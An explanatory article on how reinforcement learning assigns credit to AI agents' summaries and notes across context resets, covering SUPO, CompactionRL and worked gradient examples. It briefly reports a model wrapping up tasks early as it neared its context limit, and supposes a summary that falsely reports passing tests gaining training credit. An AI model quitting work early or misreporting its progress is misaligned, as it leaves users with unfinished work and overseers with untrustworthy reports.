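# Credit assignment across context resets in reinforcement learning for agents

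## How an agent continues a task after its context is cleared

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions led to a result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It takes a new form in AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to write software, search the web or run experiments. A long task produces more text than the model can read at once, so the software around the agent clears the text from time to time, and the agent continues from a summary or its own notes. When developers train agents this way, the score often arrives only at the end, after the software has cleared most of the text that led to it.

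### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the limited stretch of text it can read when it produces the next token. Instructions, tool results and the model's own reasoning all take up room in the window. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives its size as 200,000 or one million tokens, depending on the Claude model.

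Agents have several reasons to clear the context window, even one that holds a million tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, and some tasks run into the millions of tokens. Models also recall information less accurately as the window fills. And developers often train with much smaller windows than they deploy. The coding agents in *AutoCompact* (2026) had 32,000-token sequences during reinforcement learning and a 256,000-token window in evaluation, so a model can reach the limit far sooner in training than in use.

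The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text in the window. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An episode is one complete training attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final reward, and it may span many contexts. A segment is the part of an episode that the model generates within one context, including any summary at its end.

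An outcome reward is a single score for the result of an episode, given at the end. For a coding agent, the result is the final state of the environment, meaning the code and the computer it runs on. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose reward is based on correctness, succinctness and sound engineering practice.

The advantage measures how much better or worse an outcome was than expected. If a model solves a task in three attempts out of ten, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the expected reward is 0.3, so a success has an advantage of 0.7 and a failure has an advantage of −0.3. A policy gradient, the usual training rule, weights updates by the advantage, so tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in similar contexts and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely.

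### What survives a reset

Engineers use "context reset" in two senses. An engineer at Anthropic, writing about software for long-running agents, uses it narrowly to mean clearing the context window completely and starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff. The engineer contrasts this with compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier text and the same agent continues. The wider sense covers both, and it suits the question of credit assignment better because in either case the agent's later work depends on the information carried across the reset. A later context is one that begins after a reset, within the same episode, and starts with only that information.

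An agent can continue a task from a summary of its earlier context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model compresses the message history into a summary that keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but drops redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that this can lose details whose importance shows only later. When the model writes the summary, it has to guess what the rest of the task will need. It may not detect a wrong guess later, because nothing in its new context shows that something is missing.

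A poor summary can make an agent fail its task. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used the same model for the coding throughout and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. Success on a sample of 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 percent across three summary-writing models, although the agents needed only about one summary per task. That gap of 13 problems is large enough to take seriously, but the sample is too small to establish the size of the effect.

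An agent can write notes to a file and read them back after a reset. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory in which it can create, edit and delete files. Anthropic's software automatically adds an instruction to check the directory first and record progress, which includes the warning "Your context window might be reset at any moment." In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, Claude played the video game Pokémon for thousands of steps, kept maps and tallies in its notes, and used them to resume training sequences after each reset.

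An agent that relies on memory files loses whatever it never wrote down and, in practice, whatever it wrote but does not reread. Compaction usually forces a summary when the context window is nearly full, whereas an agent with a memory directory has to interrupt its work to write a note, often before it is clear that the note will be useful.

Finished code stays on disk when an agent's context is cleared, but the reasons behind it are mostly lost unless comments or version-control messages record them, and abandoned attempts may leave no trace. For this reason, Anthropic ranks failed approaches as the most important entries in a progress file in its advice on long-running scientific coding. Its sample entry describes a method for solving differential equations that did not work on the equations at hand, and the method that replaced it. The code would show only the replacement, so without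 the entry the agent might well spend an hour trying the first method again.

### Composer and the Doom task

A published run by Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, shows these routes working together. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe the cycle that the model follows:

1. Composer works from a prompt until its context reaches a fixed length. Cursor has tested triggers of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens.
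2. The harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, inserts a request to summarise the context.
3. Composer reasons in a scratch space about what to keep, then writes the summary.
4. Work resumes from the summary and some conversation state: the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

The task, make-doom-for-mips, comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of problems that agents solve through a command line. The agent receives the source code of the video game Doom, a file with code that saves each frame as an image, and vm.js, a program that imitates a computer with a MIPS processor. The agent must turn the source code into a program that vm.js can run, and almost nothing else is specified in the prompt.

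An early research checkpoint of Composer (a version of the model saved partway through development) solved the task in 170 turns. It summarised its own work more than once, reducing more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. This was a test, so no weights changed, but Cursor uses the same summarising procedure in training.

The summary that Cassano and Rush print dates from a point when the program still did not work. It states the user's goal, then describes the work so far in enough detail to reconstruct most of what happened. The imitation computer numbers system calls, the requests a program makes to open, read or write a file, in its own way. A program built with the standard tools would therefore have failed, so the agent wrote a small C library to replace the usual one. The first build crashed immediately, which the agent fixed by changing two compiler settings. Then vm.js ran out of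 memory, so the agent rewrote its memory-handling code.

Several entries in the summary are useful only to a reader who has not seen the work. One says not to strip the program, which would delete its table of names. Programmers routinely do this to make a file smaller, but vm.js needs the table to find where the program begins. Another entry warns that the agent's own repair, which makes reads outside valid memory return zero, "can hide bugs". The changes to vm.js are labeled as important for "the other assistant". The label is useful because the user had supplied that file, and an agent opening it in a later context without the summary would have had little reason to suspect that it had been altered by an agent.

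The most forward-looking part lists what is still broken and what remains to be done "for the next assistant". The program had run for 626,581,578 instructions without producing an image, then got stuck in abort, the routine that programs call to stop after a serious error. The agent suspected that the game had too little memory and proposed larger settings to try. It also listed next steps: to find what calls abort, fix the error handling, trace the calls that lead from start-up to the first drawn frame, check that the image file opens and closes properly, and rerun until the image exists. The run eventually produced an image, but Cassano and Rush do not report which of these leads helped.

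The agent seems to have supplied the phrase "the next assistant" itself, since Cursor's request contained little more than an instruction to summarise the conversation. It may have picked up this style before reinforcement learning, because handoff notes between colleagues are presumably common in the text from which language models learn. Cassano and Rush print one summary from one successful run, and none from the model before its reinforcement learning, so the example cannot show that reinforcement learning produced this way of writing.

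Methods of this kind are already in commercial use. Cursor introduced self-summarisation with Composer 1.5 and kept it for Composer 2, giving the final reward to every token the model produces in the chain of contexts. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presents the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows, and reports tasks that ran for more than 24 hours. Li and colleagues say their method, which trains summaries and task work under one reward, is part of the training of GLM-5.2, a large open model. Cursor's *Composer* page now offers Composer 2.5, and *GLM-5.3* builds on the same base model as GLM-5.2.

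### Four boundaries

A context reset is one of several kinds of stopping point, and confusing them leads to mistaken conclusions about what training does to agents.

| Boundary | What stops | What can carry on | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a context | The working text | Summary, memory files, environment | Usually none yet |
| End of an episode | The attempt at the task | The effect on the weights | The outcome reward arrives |
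| End of training | Changes to the weights | The final weights | None afterwards |
| End of a deployed conversation | The exchange with the user | Memory files and the user's own files | Normally none |

Agents can behave as if the end of a context were the end of the task. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it believed was its context limit, which the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not fix this, so the engineers started fresh agents from handoff files. The next model they used, Opus 4.5, largely did not show this behavior.

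An agent loses more at the end of an episode than at the end of a context. Composer works in an isolated container, so a note from one training attempt does not ordinarily reach another. Cursor also never trains on the same prompt twice, although it runs a group of attempts on each. An episode instead affects later ones through changes to the model's weights. Cursor's system can also load new weights while an attempt is under way, so a later context may run on a slightly different model from the one that wrote its summary.

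Training normally stops before deployment, and the weights then stay fixed. However, Cursor also trains Composer on real user interactions and releases an improved checkpoint several times a day, so a conversation with a customer can supply a reward.

A deployed conversation need not correspond to a single context or episode. Compaction on Anthropic's servers lets one conversation continue past the context window limit. A new Claude Code session starts with a fresh window, but instructions from the user and notes that Claude writes for itself carry over, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. A note in deployment can therefore affect work long after the conversation that produced it has ended, whereas in an isolated training episode it has no effect on the reward once the episode is over.

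When the outcome reward arrives, the context that wrote a given note no longer exists, and the reward cannot improve that note. The reward changes the weights, which affects how the agent writes notes, reads them and works in future contexts. This training might produce an agent that takes on extra work in one context that raises the final reward only through a later context. Such an agent would have a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, whatever motive or habit lies behind it. The reward stops at the end of the episode, but whether the disposition would stop there too is an open question.

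## How a final reward reinforces text from earlier contexts

A context reset clears the agent's context window, but the training system keeps a log of the whole episode, so it can still train on text the agent can no longer read. For each context, the log holds the prompt, any summary or notes from earlier, the tool results and every token the model generated. When the outcome reward arrives, the system loads each logged context, calculates the probability the model assigns to the tokens it generated there, and adjusts the weights to raise or lower those probabilities.

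Training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens that the model wrote. In *FOCUS* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, the model's turns and summaries receive credit, while tool results and the harness's fixed text do not. Tool results still affect training because the model chose its next tokens with those results in context. For Composer, the credited tokens would include the scratch reasoning before each summary.

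### The gradient as a sum over segments

The policy gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the expected reward fastest. *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives this gradient for agents that summarise their own work, and uses it as the basis for a training method called SUPO (summarization augmented policy optimization). The same team published a peer-reviewed version, *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

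They describe an episode as a chain of turns. At turn t the model reads a context, sₜ, and generates an action, aₜ, which can be a tool call with its reasoning, a summary or a final answer. A fixed rule then builds the next context:

- If the text is still shorter than a set threshold, the harness appends the action and the tool result.
- If the text has reached the threshold, the harness also appends an instruction to summarise.
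- If the model has just written a summary, the harness deletes everything except the original prompt and that summary.

An episode with I summaries has I + 1 segments, each ending in a summary except the last. The theorem gives the gradient of the expected reward, J, as

∇J = E[ R · Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

R is the outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer passes a check and 0 otherwise. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gives to an action in the context where it took that action, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely there. The inner sum runs over the turns of segment i, including the summary at its end, and the outer sum runs over the segments. E is an average over all the episodes that the model might produce. (The theorem as Lu and colleagues print it has the summary's term inside the sum over turns, which would count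 each summary many times. A general line in their proof counts it once, as here.)

For a turn in the third segment, sₜ contains the original prompt, the summary from the end of the second segment, and everything that has happened since. It includes text from the first segment only if the summaries preserved it. The same final reward R multiplies every term, including those from the earliest segments.

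The proof starts from the probability of a complete episode, which is the product of the probability of the prompt, the model's probability for each action, and the probability of each next context given the action. The expected reward is the sum of probability times reward over all possible episodes. The reward of a given episode does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities need differentiating. The identity ∇P = P ∇ log P turns the derivative into an average over episodes, and the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum. The prompt, the tools and the reset rule do not depend on the weights, so their terms are zero, which leaves one ∇ log π term per action. Grouping those terms by segment gives the theorem.

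This argument still holds when the context is reset instead of growing, because a reset is just another rule for building the next context. The theorem is the ordinary policy gradient applied to that rule. It is useful in practice because existing training software can process each segment as if it were a complete episode with an unusual prompt.

The formula contains no derivative that runs from a later context back through the summary into earlier text. A recurrent neural network passes numbers from one step to the next, so training can calculate how a small change in an early number would have altered the final error. A summary consists of words that the model sampled, and the next context takes them as fixed input. Training therefore never calculates which sentence of the summary helped, or how the later work would have gone with a different one. A note gains credit because episodes that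 contained it scored better than episodes that did not. The gradient is still correct on average, because any effect of the note on later work shows up in how often a reward follows it.

### Replaying the contexts the agent saw

The theorem requires the probability of each token in the context where the model generated it. Training software can compute this probability in the wrong context, because it normally treats an episode as one continuous sequence. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), on training agents to operate computers, handles compaction by splitting the episode into continuous segments. Treating every step as a separate training example would also preserve the right contexts, but it would repeat much of the computation, because neighbouring steps share most of their text.

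*MemoryWalker* (2026), by Zinco J and colleagues at Alibaba, describes two training shortcuts that fail. Each time a harness removes text, the history branches into a version with the text and a version without it. Some training software keeps only the final branch. It can then evaluate early actions against a history that already reflects later events, which leaks information from the future. Other software replays all the branches in one long sequence, so the model trains on contexts that never occur in use.

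Suppose an agent's second context contained only a short note, but the training sequence contains the whole first context followed by the note. After a success, the update makes the agent's second-context actions more likely given both the first context and the note. In deployment, the agent will see only the note. Training has not directly strengthened the right response to the note alone, and it may have taught the model to rely on details that a reset deletes.

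Zinco J and colleagues offer two exact corrections. One, LogitTree, processes each stretch of the episode separately, which takes K + 1 backward passes (the compute-intensive step that calculates the gradient) for K removals. The other uses an attention mask to block each token from attending to text that was not in its context at the time. It takes only one pass but requires custom low-level code and a full record of what the harness removed. For harnesses that do not expose that record, an approximation that takes less compute trains the model to make the same predictions from the compressed context as it makes from the text before compression.

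The team tested these methods on seven web-search benchmarks with five agent systems, including Claude Code. Uncorrected training widened the gap between the probabilities computed in training and those from the original episode, especially in batches with many removals. The exact corrections kept the gap as small as in training without compression, and the approximation closed most of it. SUPO avoids the problem for its own summaries because it trains each segment on the prompt and summary that the model had during the episode.

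### A good note and a bad note

An episode with two contexts is enough to show how credit reaches a note. The first context writes either a good note or a bad one, each with probability 0.5. The second context reads the note and finishes the task, succeeding with probability 0.8 after a good note and 0.3 after a bad one. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Measured against that average, a good note has an advantage of +0.25 and a bad note −0.25. (Replacing the reward with the advantage does not change the expected gradient, and it usually reduces the noise.)

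A single adjustable number, called a logit, controls the choice of note. Raising it makes a good note more likely, and at zero the two notes are equally likely. If p is the probability of a good note, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 1 − p for a good note and −p for a bad one, which here means +0.5 and −0.5. The expected gradient is therefore

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.25) = 0.125

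Both terms are positive. Training makes the good note more likely after episodes that contain it and the bad note less likely after episodes that contain it. The calculation does not refer to the content of either note.

A real system sees individual successes and failures instead of these averages. A success has an advantage of 0.45 and a failure −0.55, which gives four possible updates:

| Note in the first context | Result in the second context | Probability | Update to the logit |
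|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Success | 0.40 | +0.225 |
| Good | Failure | 0.10 | −0.275 |
| Bad | Success | 0.15 | −0.225 |
| Bad | Failure | 0.35 | +0.275 |

The updates average 0.125 with a standard deviation of about 0.215, and a quarter of episodes move the logit in the wrong direction. Cassano and Rush write that training Composer in this way downweights "poor summaries that lost critical information". This is true on average, but a poor summary is still reinforced whenever the later work succeeds despite it.

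If the second context instead ignores the note and succeeds with probability 0.55 either way, the expected gradient falls to zero, because good and bad notes precede success equally often. Each update still moves the logit by 0.225 or 0.275, and half of the updates move it up. Averaged over eight episodes, this random movement is typically about 0.088, or roughly 70 percent of the gradient that a useful note produces.

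Text that had no effect on the outcome can therefore receive substantial updates. A successful episode reinforces every choice the model made in it, including false starts, sign-off phrases and notes that had no influence on the later work. Over many episodes these updates tend to cancel, because the same successes reinforce whichever sign-off phrase the model happens to write. But if chance makes one phrase almost certain in a particular training run, the model will rarely write the alternatives, so they will rarely be reinforced, and a useless phrase could become a habit. The appearance of a habit during training is thus weak evidence, on its own, that it raised the reward.

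Learning to write notes and learning to use them also depend on each other. Suppose the second context uses the note with probability q, and otherwise succeeds with probability 0.55. The gradient on the note's logit becomes 0.125 × q, so an agent that never uses its notes gets no training signal to write better ones. Using notes regardless of their quality raises the expected reward only if good notes are more common than bad ones. An untrained agent could in principle get stuck, with notes not worth reading and no training signal to improve them. In practice, language models start with some ability to summarise. Before Lu and colleagues applied any reinforcement learning, their search agent reached 31 percent accuracy when it could continue from its own summaries, against 28 percent in a single context.

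### Earlier work on memory as an action

Long before language models, researchers used rewards to train agents to write notes to themselves. In the late 1990s, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, studied agents that could see only their current surroundings and a few bits of external memory. The agents' actions included setting and clearing those bits, which the researchers compared to making a grocery list or tying a string around a finger. They called the approach stigmergy, a term for how the results of an insect's activity stimulate further activity.

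In one of their tasks, a cart travels along a line of five locations from an unloading point to a loading point and back. The cart cannot sense whether it is loaded, and the locations in between look the same in both directions, so without memory it cannot tell which way to go. With one bit of memory, it can set the bit at the unloading point and drive right while the bit stays set, then clear the bit at the loading point and drive left. The only reward comes when the cart returns to the unloading point, so clearing the bit earns no immediate reward.

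Peshkin and colleagues trained the cart with VAPS(1), a simplified version of an algorithm by Baird and Moore. For each observation and action, the algorithm keeps a trace, which is the number of times the agent took the action minus the number expected under its policy. At the end of the trial, the algorithm multiplies the trace by the final reward. Up to a constant, the trace is the sum of the ∇ log π terms in the theorem above, with setting and clearing a bit counted like any other action.

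The trace gives the most credit to actions that were unlikely under the policy. Likewise, a policy gradient update barely changes a language model's probability for a token that was already 99 percent likely, even if every token in the episode has the same advantage. If the agent in the two-note example already writes a good note 99 percent of the time, another good note moves the logit by only 0.01 times the advantage, while a rare bad note moves it by 0.99 times the advantage.

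The comparison method was SARSA(1), which adjusts every choice in a trial towards the reward that followed it. On the original cart task, the two methods did about equally well, and most runs found the shortest route. The researchers then added a second loading point where picking up a load led to a punishment. VAPS(1) still found a nearly optimal policy, but SARSA(1) did not. According to the researchers, when the cart took the wrong load while exploring, SARSA(1) penalized all the choices along the way equally, whereas VAPS(1) put more of the blame on the unusual one. The division of credit therefore mattered even with a single bit of memory, and a summary of a thousand tokens involves far more choices that share one final reward.

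### Equal credit in SUPO

SUPO adapts GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common policy-gradient method for training language models. Lu and colleagues run eight episodes on each prompt. An episode's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.3 and each failure about −0.8. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

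Every token that the model wrote in an episode then receives that episode's advantage, whichever context it came from. This is equal credit, or what *Self-Credit* (2026) calls a "uniform-credit objective". A summary from the first context, a later irrelevant search and the final answer all receive the same advantage.

The average in this calculation could instead run over segments. Suppose one episode succeeds after three segments and another fails after one. Averaging over episodes gives a mean reward of 0.5 and advantages of +1 and −1. Averaging over segments counts the success three times, which raises the mean to 0.75 and changes the advantages to about +0.58 and −1.73. Lu and colleagues suspected that averaging over segments weakens learning from long successful episodes, and the segment-based version scored lower in both of their test environments.

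Tokens with equal advantages can still influence the update unequally, depending on how the training software combines the segments. SUPO divides by the total number of generated tokens, so each token counts the same. If the software averaged each segment separately, a token in a segment of 1,000 tokens would count nine times as much as a token in a segment of 9,000. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) correct for this imbalance in their search agents by scaling each segment's advantage by that segment's share of the episode's tokens.

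Their full method raised the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter model from 66.5 to 75.5 percent on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, while ordinary reinforcement learning with compaction lowered it to 64.0 percent. However, the full method also changed how the algorithm limits the size of updates, and it reduced accuracy on a Chinese version of the test from 75.8 to 72.0 percent. Chen and colleagues' objective also leaves out the tokens of the compressed context, so the final reward directly trains the search actions in every segment but not the summaries.

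SUPO masks episodes that run out of turns or summaries before the agent answers, so it does not train on them. Without the mask, these episodes would count as failures, as they do in the theorem, and training would discourage everything in them, including summaries that might have been good. When Lu and colleagues removed the mask, their agents learned to finish more tasks within a single context, and the success rate of training episodes that included a summary fell to zero. The mask also removes a direct penalty for working too long, although by the published formula a masked episode still counts in its group's average.

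Lu and colleagues tested SUPO in two environments. CodeGym consists of programming problems turned into puzzles, which the agent must solve by calling supplied functions, without writing code. In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent answers hard research questions by searching a fixed collection of documents.

| Training method | CodeGym accuracy | BrowseComp-Plus accuracy | Tool calls per BrowseComp-Plus question |
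|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO in one context | 44.5% | 39.0% | 6.7 |
| SUPO | 47.7% | 53.0% | 19.2 |
| SUPO, averaging over segments | 42.1% | 49.0% | 17.5 |
| SUPO, without the mask | 45.3% | 44.0% | 10.7 |

On CodeGym, SUPO used a 4,000-token window for up to eight segments, and GRPO used a single 32,000-token window, so both had the same maximum total. SUPO scored 3.2 points higher. That is a difference of four problems out of 128, too few to establish that SUPO is better, but it suggests that an agent can do comparable work in a window one-eighth the size.

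The gain of 14.0 points on BrowseComp-Plus is larger but harder to interpret. Both methods had windows of 64,000 tokens, but SUPO could use up to three of them and GRPO only one, and the SUPO agent made almost three times as many tool calls. The result shows that SUPO as a whole works better than stopping at the limit of one window, but not how much of the gain came from better summaries and how much from more searching. The three SUPO versions are easier to compare with each other because they had the same total token limit, but with 100 test questions, the four-point difference between the ways of averaging could easily be due to chance.

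The trained agent could also continue for longer than it had in training. SUPO allowed at most two summaries per episode when training on BrowseComp-Plus. When Lu and colleagues raised the limit to as many as 23 in testing, accuracy rose to 60 percent, the highest of any version they tried. The untrained model also improved with more summaries, so part of this gain comes from having more room to work.

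Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) found in *RECAP* that the benefit of equal credit varies by task. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, with SUPO's approach in windows of 32,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 40.7 to 58.2 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, but only from 45.8 to 46.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which is within the variation between evaluation runs. The model did have room to improve at coding, since reinforcement learning with a window of 128,000 tokens and no compaction raised its coding accuracy from 49.8 to 55.5 percent.

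Jiang and colleagues argue that the final reward is a noisy signal for any one summary, because the summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries. Their figures are consistent with this. The agents trained with equal credit averaged about 159 tool calls per coding task and 23 per search question, so chance was more likely to obscure the effect of a coding summary. But the smaller window may also have deprived the coding agent of information that no summary could replace, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

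## Unequal shares of credit between early and late contexts

Equal credit gives a summary from the first context the same advantage as the final answer, although many more chance events separate the summary from the result. Some training methods therefore treat early contexts differently, which changes what an agent can learn about writing notes from the final reward. CompactionRL gives early contexts smaller updates, ReSum-GRPO trains their searches but not their summaries, and Traverse does not train on early contexts.

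### A critic in place of a group average

CompactionRL, Li and colleagues' method for coding agents, trains summaries and task work on the same final reward, as SUPO does, but counts each summary as a separate segment. The harness requests a summary when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in the context window, up to three times per episode. The next context starts with the summary and an exact copy of the two most recent turns.

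SUPO compares eight attempts at the same task. CompactionRL makes one attempt and compares the result with the reward predicted by a critic, a second model that reads a context. Li and colleagues give two reasons for using a critic. First, finished attempts in a group have to wait for the slowest one, and compaction makes their lengths vary more. The agent's weights keep changing during the wait, so the finished attempts come from an increasingly outdated policy. Second, a group average is a single number for the whole episode, whereas a critic can make a new prediction after each reset. If a summary has lost the name of the file that contains the bug, the critic can in principle predict a lower reward from the next context.

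The critic starts as a copy of the agent with an extra output for its prediction. It trains alone for 50 steps and then gets two updates for each update to the agent.

CompactionRL turns the critic's predictions into advantages with a standard method called generalized advantage estimation (GAE). For each token t, GAE first calculates a residual:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

V(xₜ) is the critic's prediction before the token, and V(xₜ₊₁) is its prediction after it. The reward rₜ is zero until the end, and Li and colleagues set γ, the discount on future rewards, to 1. A residual is therefore the change in the predicted reward, except at the last token, where it is the actual reward minus the last prediction.

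The advantage adds the later residuals to this one, with declining weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is only the immediate change in the prediction. This estimate has little noise but is wrong whenever the critic is wrong. If λ and γ are both 1, the predictions in between cancel out and leave R − V(xₜ), the final reward minus the prediction before the token. This estimate relies less on the critic, but it includes all the randomness in the later work.

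### A reward at the end of every segment

Training software processes the segments separately, so the simplest approach is to treat each one as a complete attempt and place the final reward at its last token. The last token of the first summary then has an advantage of R − V(xₜ), as if the task had ended there. Li and colleagues argue that this gives early text too much credit, because the reward appears much closer than it was. The calculation also leaves out the critic's predictions in later contexts, which could have been used to credit part of the result to later work.

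Their correction multiplies every advantage in a segment by

(γλ)^N

where N is the number of trained tokens in all later segments. The final reward then has the weight that matches its real distance from each token.

If λ is 1 − 1/45,000, the last token of a summary keeps about 64 percent of its weight when 20,000 trained tokens follow it and about 26 percent when 60,000 follow.

Li and colleagues set λ = 1 − 1/(1.5l), where l is the "response length", so the example corresponds to a length of 30,000 tokens. They do not specify whether l is the length of a segment or of the whole episode. If l is the length of the episode, even the first token keeps about half its weight, however long the episode is. If l is the length of each summary, a 1,000-token summary followed by 20,000 tokens of work would receive almost no update. That reading seems unlikely, because training the summaries improved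 their results.

The correction only approximates GAE across the whole episode. It shrinks every residual in an early segment, even those right next to a token, which GAE would leave at full weight. An exact calculation would have to pass residuals from later segments back to earlier ones, so the software could no longer process the segments in parallel.

The earlier example of a good note and a bad note shows the difference. The expected reward is 0.55 before the note, 0.8 after a good note and 0.3 after a bad one. Assume that the critic knows these values, that its prediction then stays the same until the result arrives, and that 60,000 trained tokens follow the note. The note's advantage under each method is:

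| Note | Result | Reward at the end of every segment | CompactionRL's correction | GAE across the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Success | +0.45 | +0.12 | +0.30 |
| Good | Failure | −0.55 | −0.14 | +0.04 |
| Bad | Success | +0.45 | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| Bad | Failure | −0.55 | −0.14 | −0.33 |

With GAE across the episode, a bad note has a negative advantage even when the later work succeeds, because the fall in the prediction from 0.55 to 0.3 counts in full while the later recovery is weighted at only 26 percent. The other two methods reinforce every note that precedes a success and discourage every note that precedes a failure.

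A good note has an average advantage of +0.25 both with the reward at the end of every segment and with GAE across the episode. So with an accurate critic, the uncorrected method does not give early notes too much credit on average. However, it makes their advantages noisy, because each early note receives the full effect of luck in the later work. CompactionRL's correction reduces the noise and the useful signal by the same proportion, leaving a good note with an average advantage of about +0.07. This can still improve training, because all the tokens change the same weights, and the correction gives more influence to later tokens, whose advantages are usually less noisy.

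When contexts reset, GAE across the episode can give credit to inaccurate summaries. If the critic's only input is the agent's current context, a summary that falsely reports passing tests may lead the critic to predict a high reward, and the summary would gain credit for that prediction. In CompactionRL, a summary's advantage depends on the actual result instead.

### Discounted credit and discounted reward

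λ and γ appear side by side in the formula, but they have different effects on what an agent learns. A value of γ below 1 changes the goal of training, because a reward that arrives after N tokens is worth only γ^N as much. λ changes how training estimates each token's contribution to the reward, while the goal stays the same.

Suppose an agent at the end of its first context can choose between two plans. A quick plan takes 20,000 more tokens and succeeds 60 percent of the time. A thorough plan takes 60,000 more tokens and succeeds 80 percent of the time. If γ were 1 − 1/45,000, the quick plan would be worth 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.38, and the thorough plan 0.8 × 0.26, or about 0.21. Training would favor the quick plan because its reward comes sooner.

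With γ = 1, the quick plan is worth 0.6 and the thorough plan 0.8. If the agent chooses each plan half the time, an accurate critic predicts 0.7 before the choice. After CompactionRL's correction, the thorough plan has an average advantage of 0.26 × 0.1, or +0.026, and the quick plan has 0.64 × −0.1, or −0.064. Training still moves the agent towards the thorough plan, but more slowly, because the correction shrinks the updates to early contexts without making early results more valuable.

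*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that supports distinguishing exact from inexact critics in ordinary GAE. With an exact critic, later residuals average zero because the critic's estimates already include everything predictable, so the average advantage is correct for any λ. An inexact critic can introduce errors when λ is below 1.

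Ren and colleagues' agents have no context resets, and their credit declines with each turn instead of each token. They keep γ at 1 and set λ to 0.8 per turn, so a residual ten turns later has a weight of 11 percent. Changing λ to 0.6 or 0.85 lowered the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus from 48.1 percent to 47.5 and 46.4 percent, respectively, but they trained only one model with each setting. Counting turns also prevents long reasoning in a later turn from reducing the credit of an earlier one. In CompactionRL, a summary receives a smaller update when the later contexts generate more text, even if the summary was just as useful.

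The proof does not cover CompactionRL's correction, which can favor short episodes if the critic is badly wrong. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 before the choice of plan instead of 0.7. Both plans then do better than predicted, with average advantages of about +0.13 for the quick plan and +0.11 for the thorough one, so training moves the agent towards the quick plan even though that plan succeeds less often. Regular training of the critic should make such a large error temporary, but the correction is neutral between early and late results only when the critic is reasonably accurate.

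### What each part of CompactionRL adds

Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters and a 64,000-token window, and GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and an 80,000-token window. The table gives the percentage of tasks each solved on its first attempt, averaged over three evaluation runs. All the agents could summarise up to three times per task during testing.

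| Training | Flash, SWE-bench Verified | Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Air, SWE-bench Verified | Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, summary tokens not trained | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Training on the task work alone produced most of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified, accounting for 4.7 of GLM-4.5-Air's 6.6 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, neither model improved noticeably until training also covered the summary tokens. Apparently, practice in working from summaries was enough to fix many software bugs, while the command-line tasks also required better summaries. When training included the summary tokens, GLM-4.5-Air's summaries grew longer instead of shorter.

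Further tests with GLM-4.5-Air removed one part of the method at a time:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| Without the cross-segment correction | 63.0 | 22.5 |
| Without token-level loss | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| SUPO | 61.8 | 21.3 |

Token-level loss, which SUPO uses, gives every trained token in a batch the same weight so that short summaries do not outweigh long stretches of work. Removing this loss eliminated almost all the benefit of training.

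CompactionRL and SUPO used the same 1,405 prompts and roughly 11,000 episodes, though SUPO took slightly more computing time. CompactionRL scored 4.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Without the correction, its lead was only 1.2 points on each. So the critic alone may have added little, and most of the advantage over equal credit appeared only when early segments also received smaller updates.

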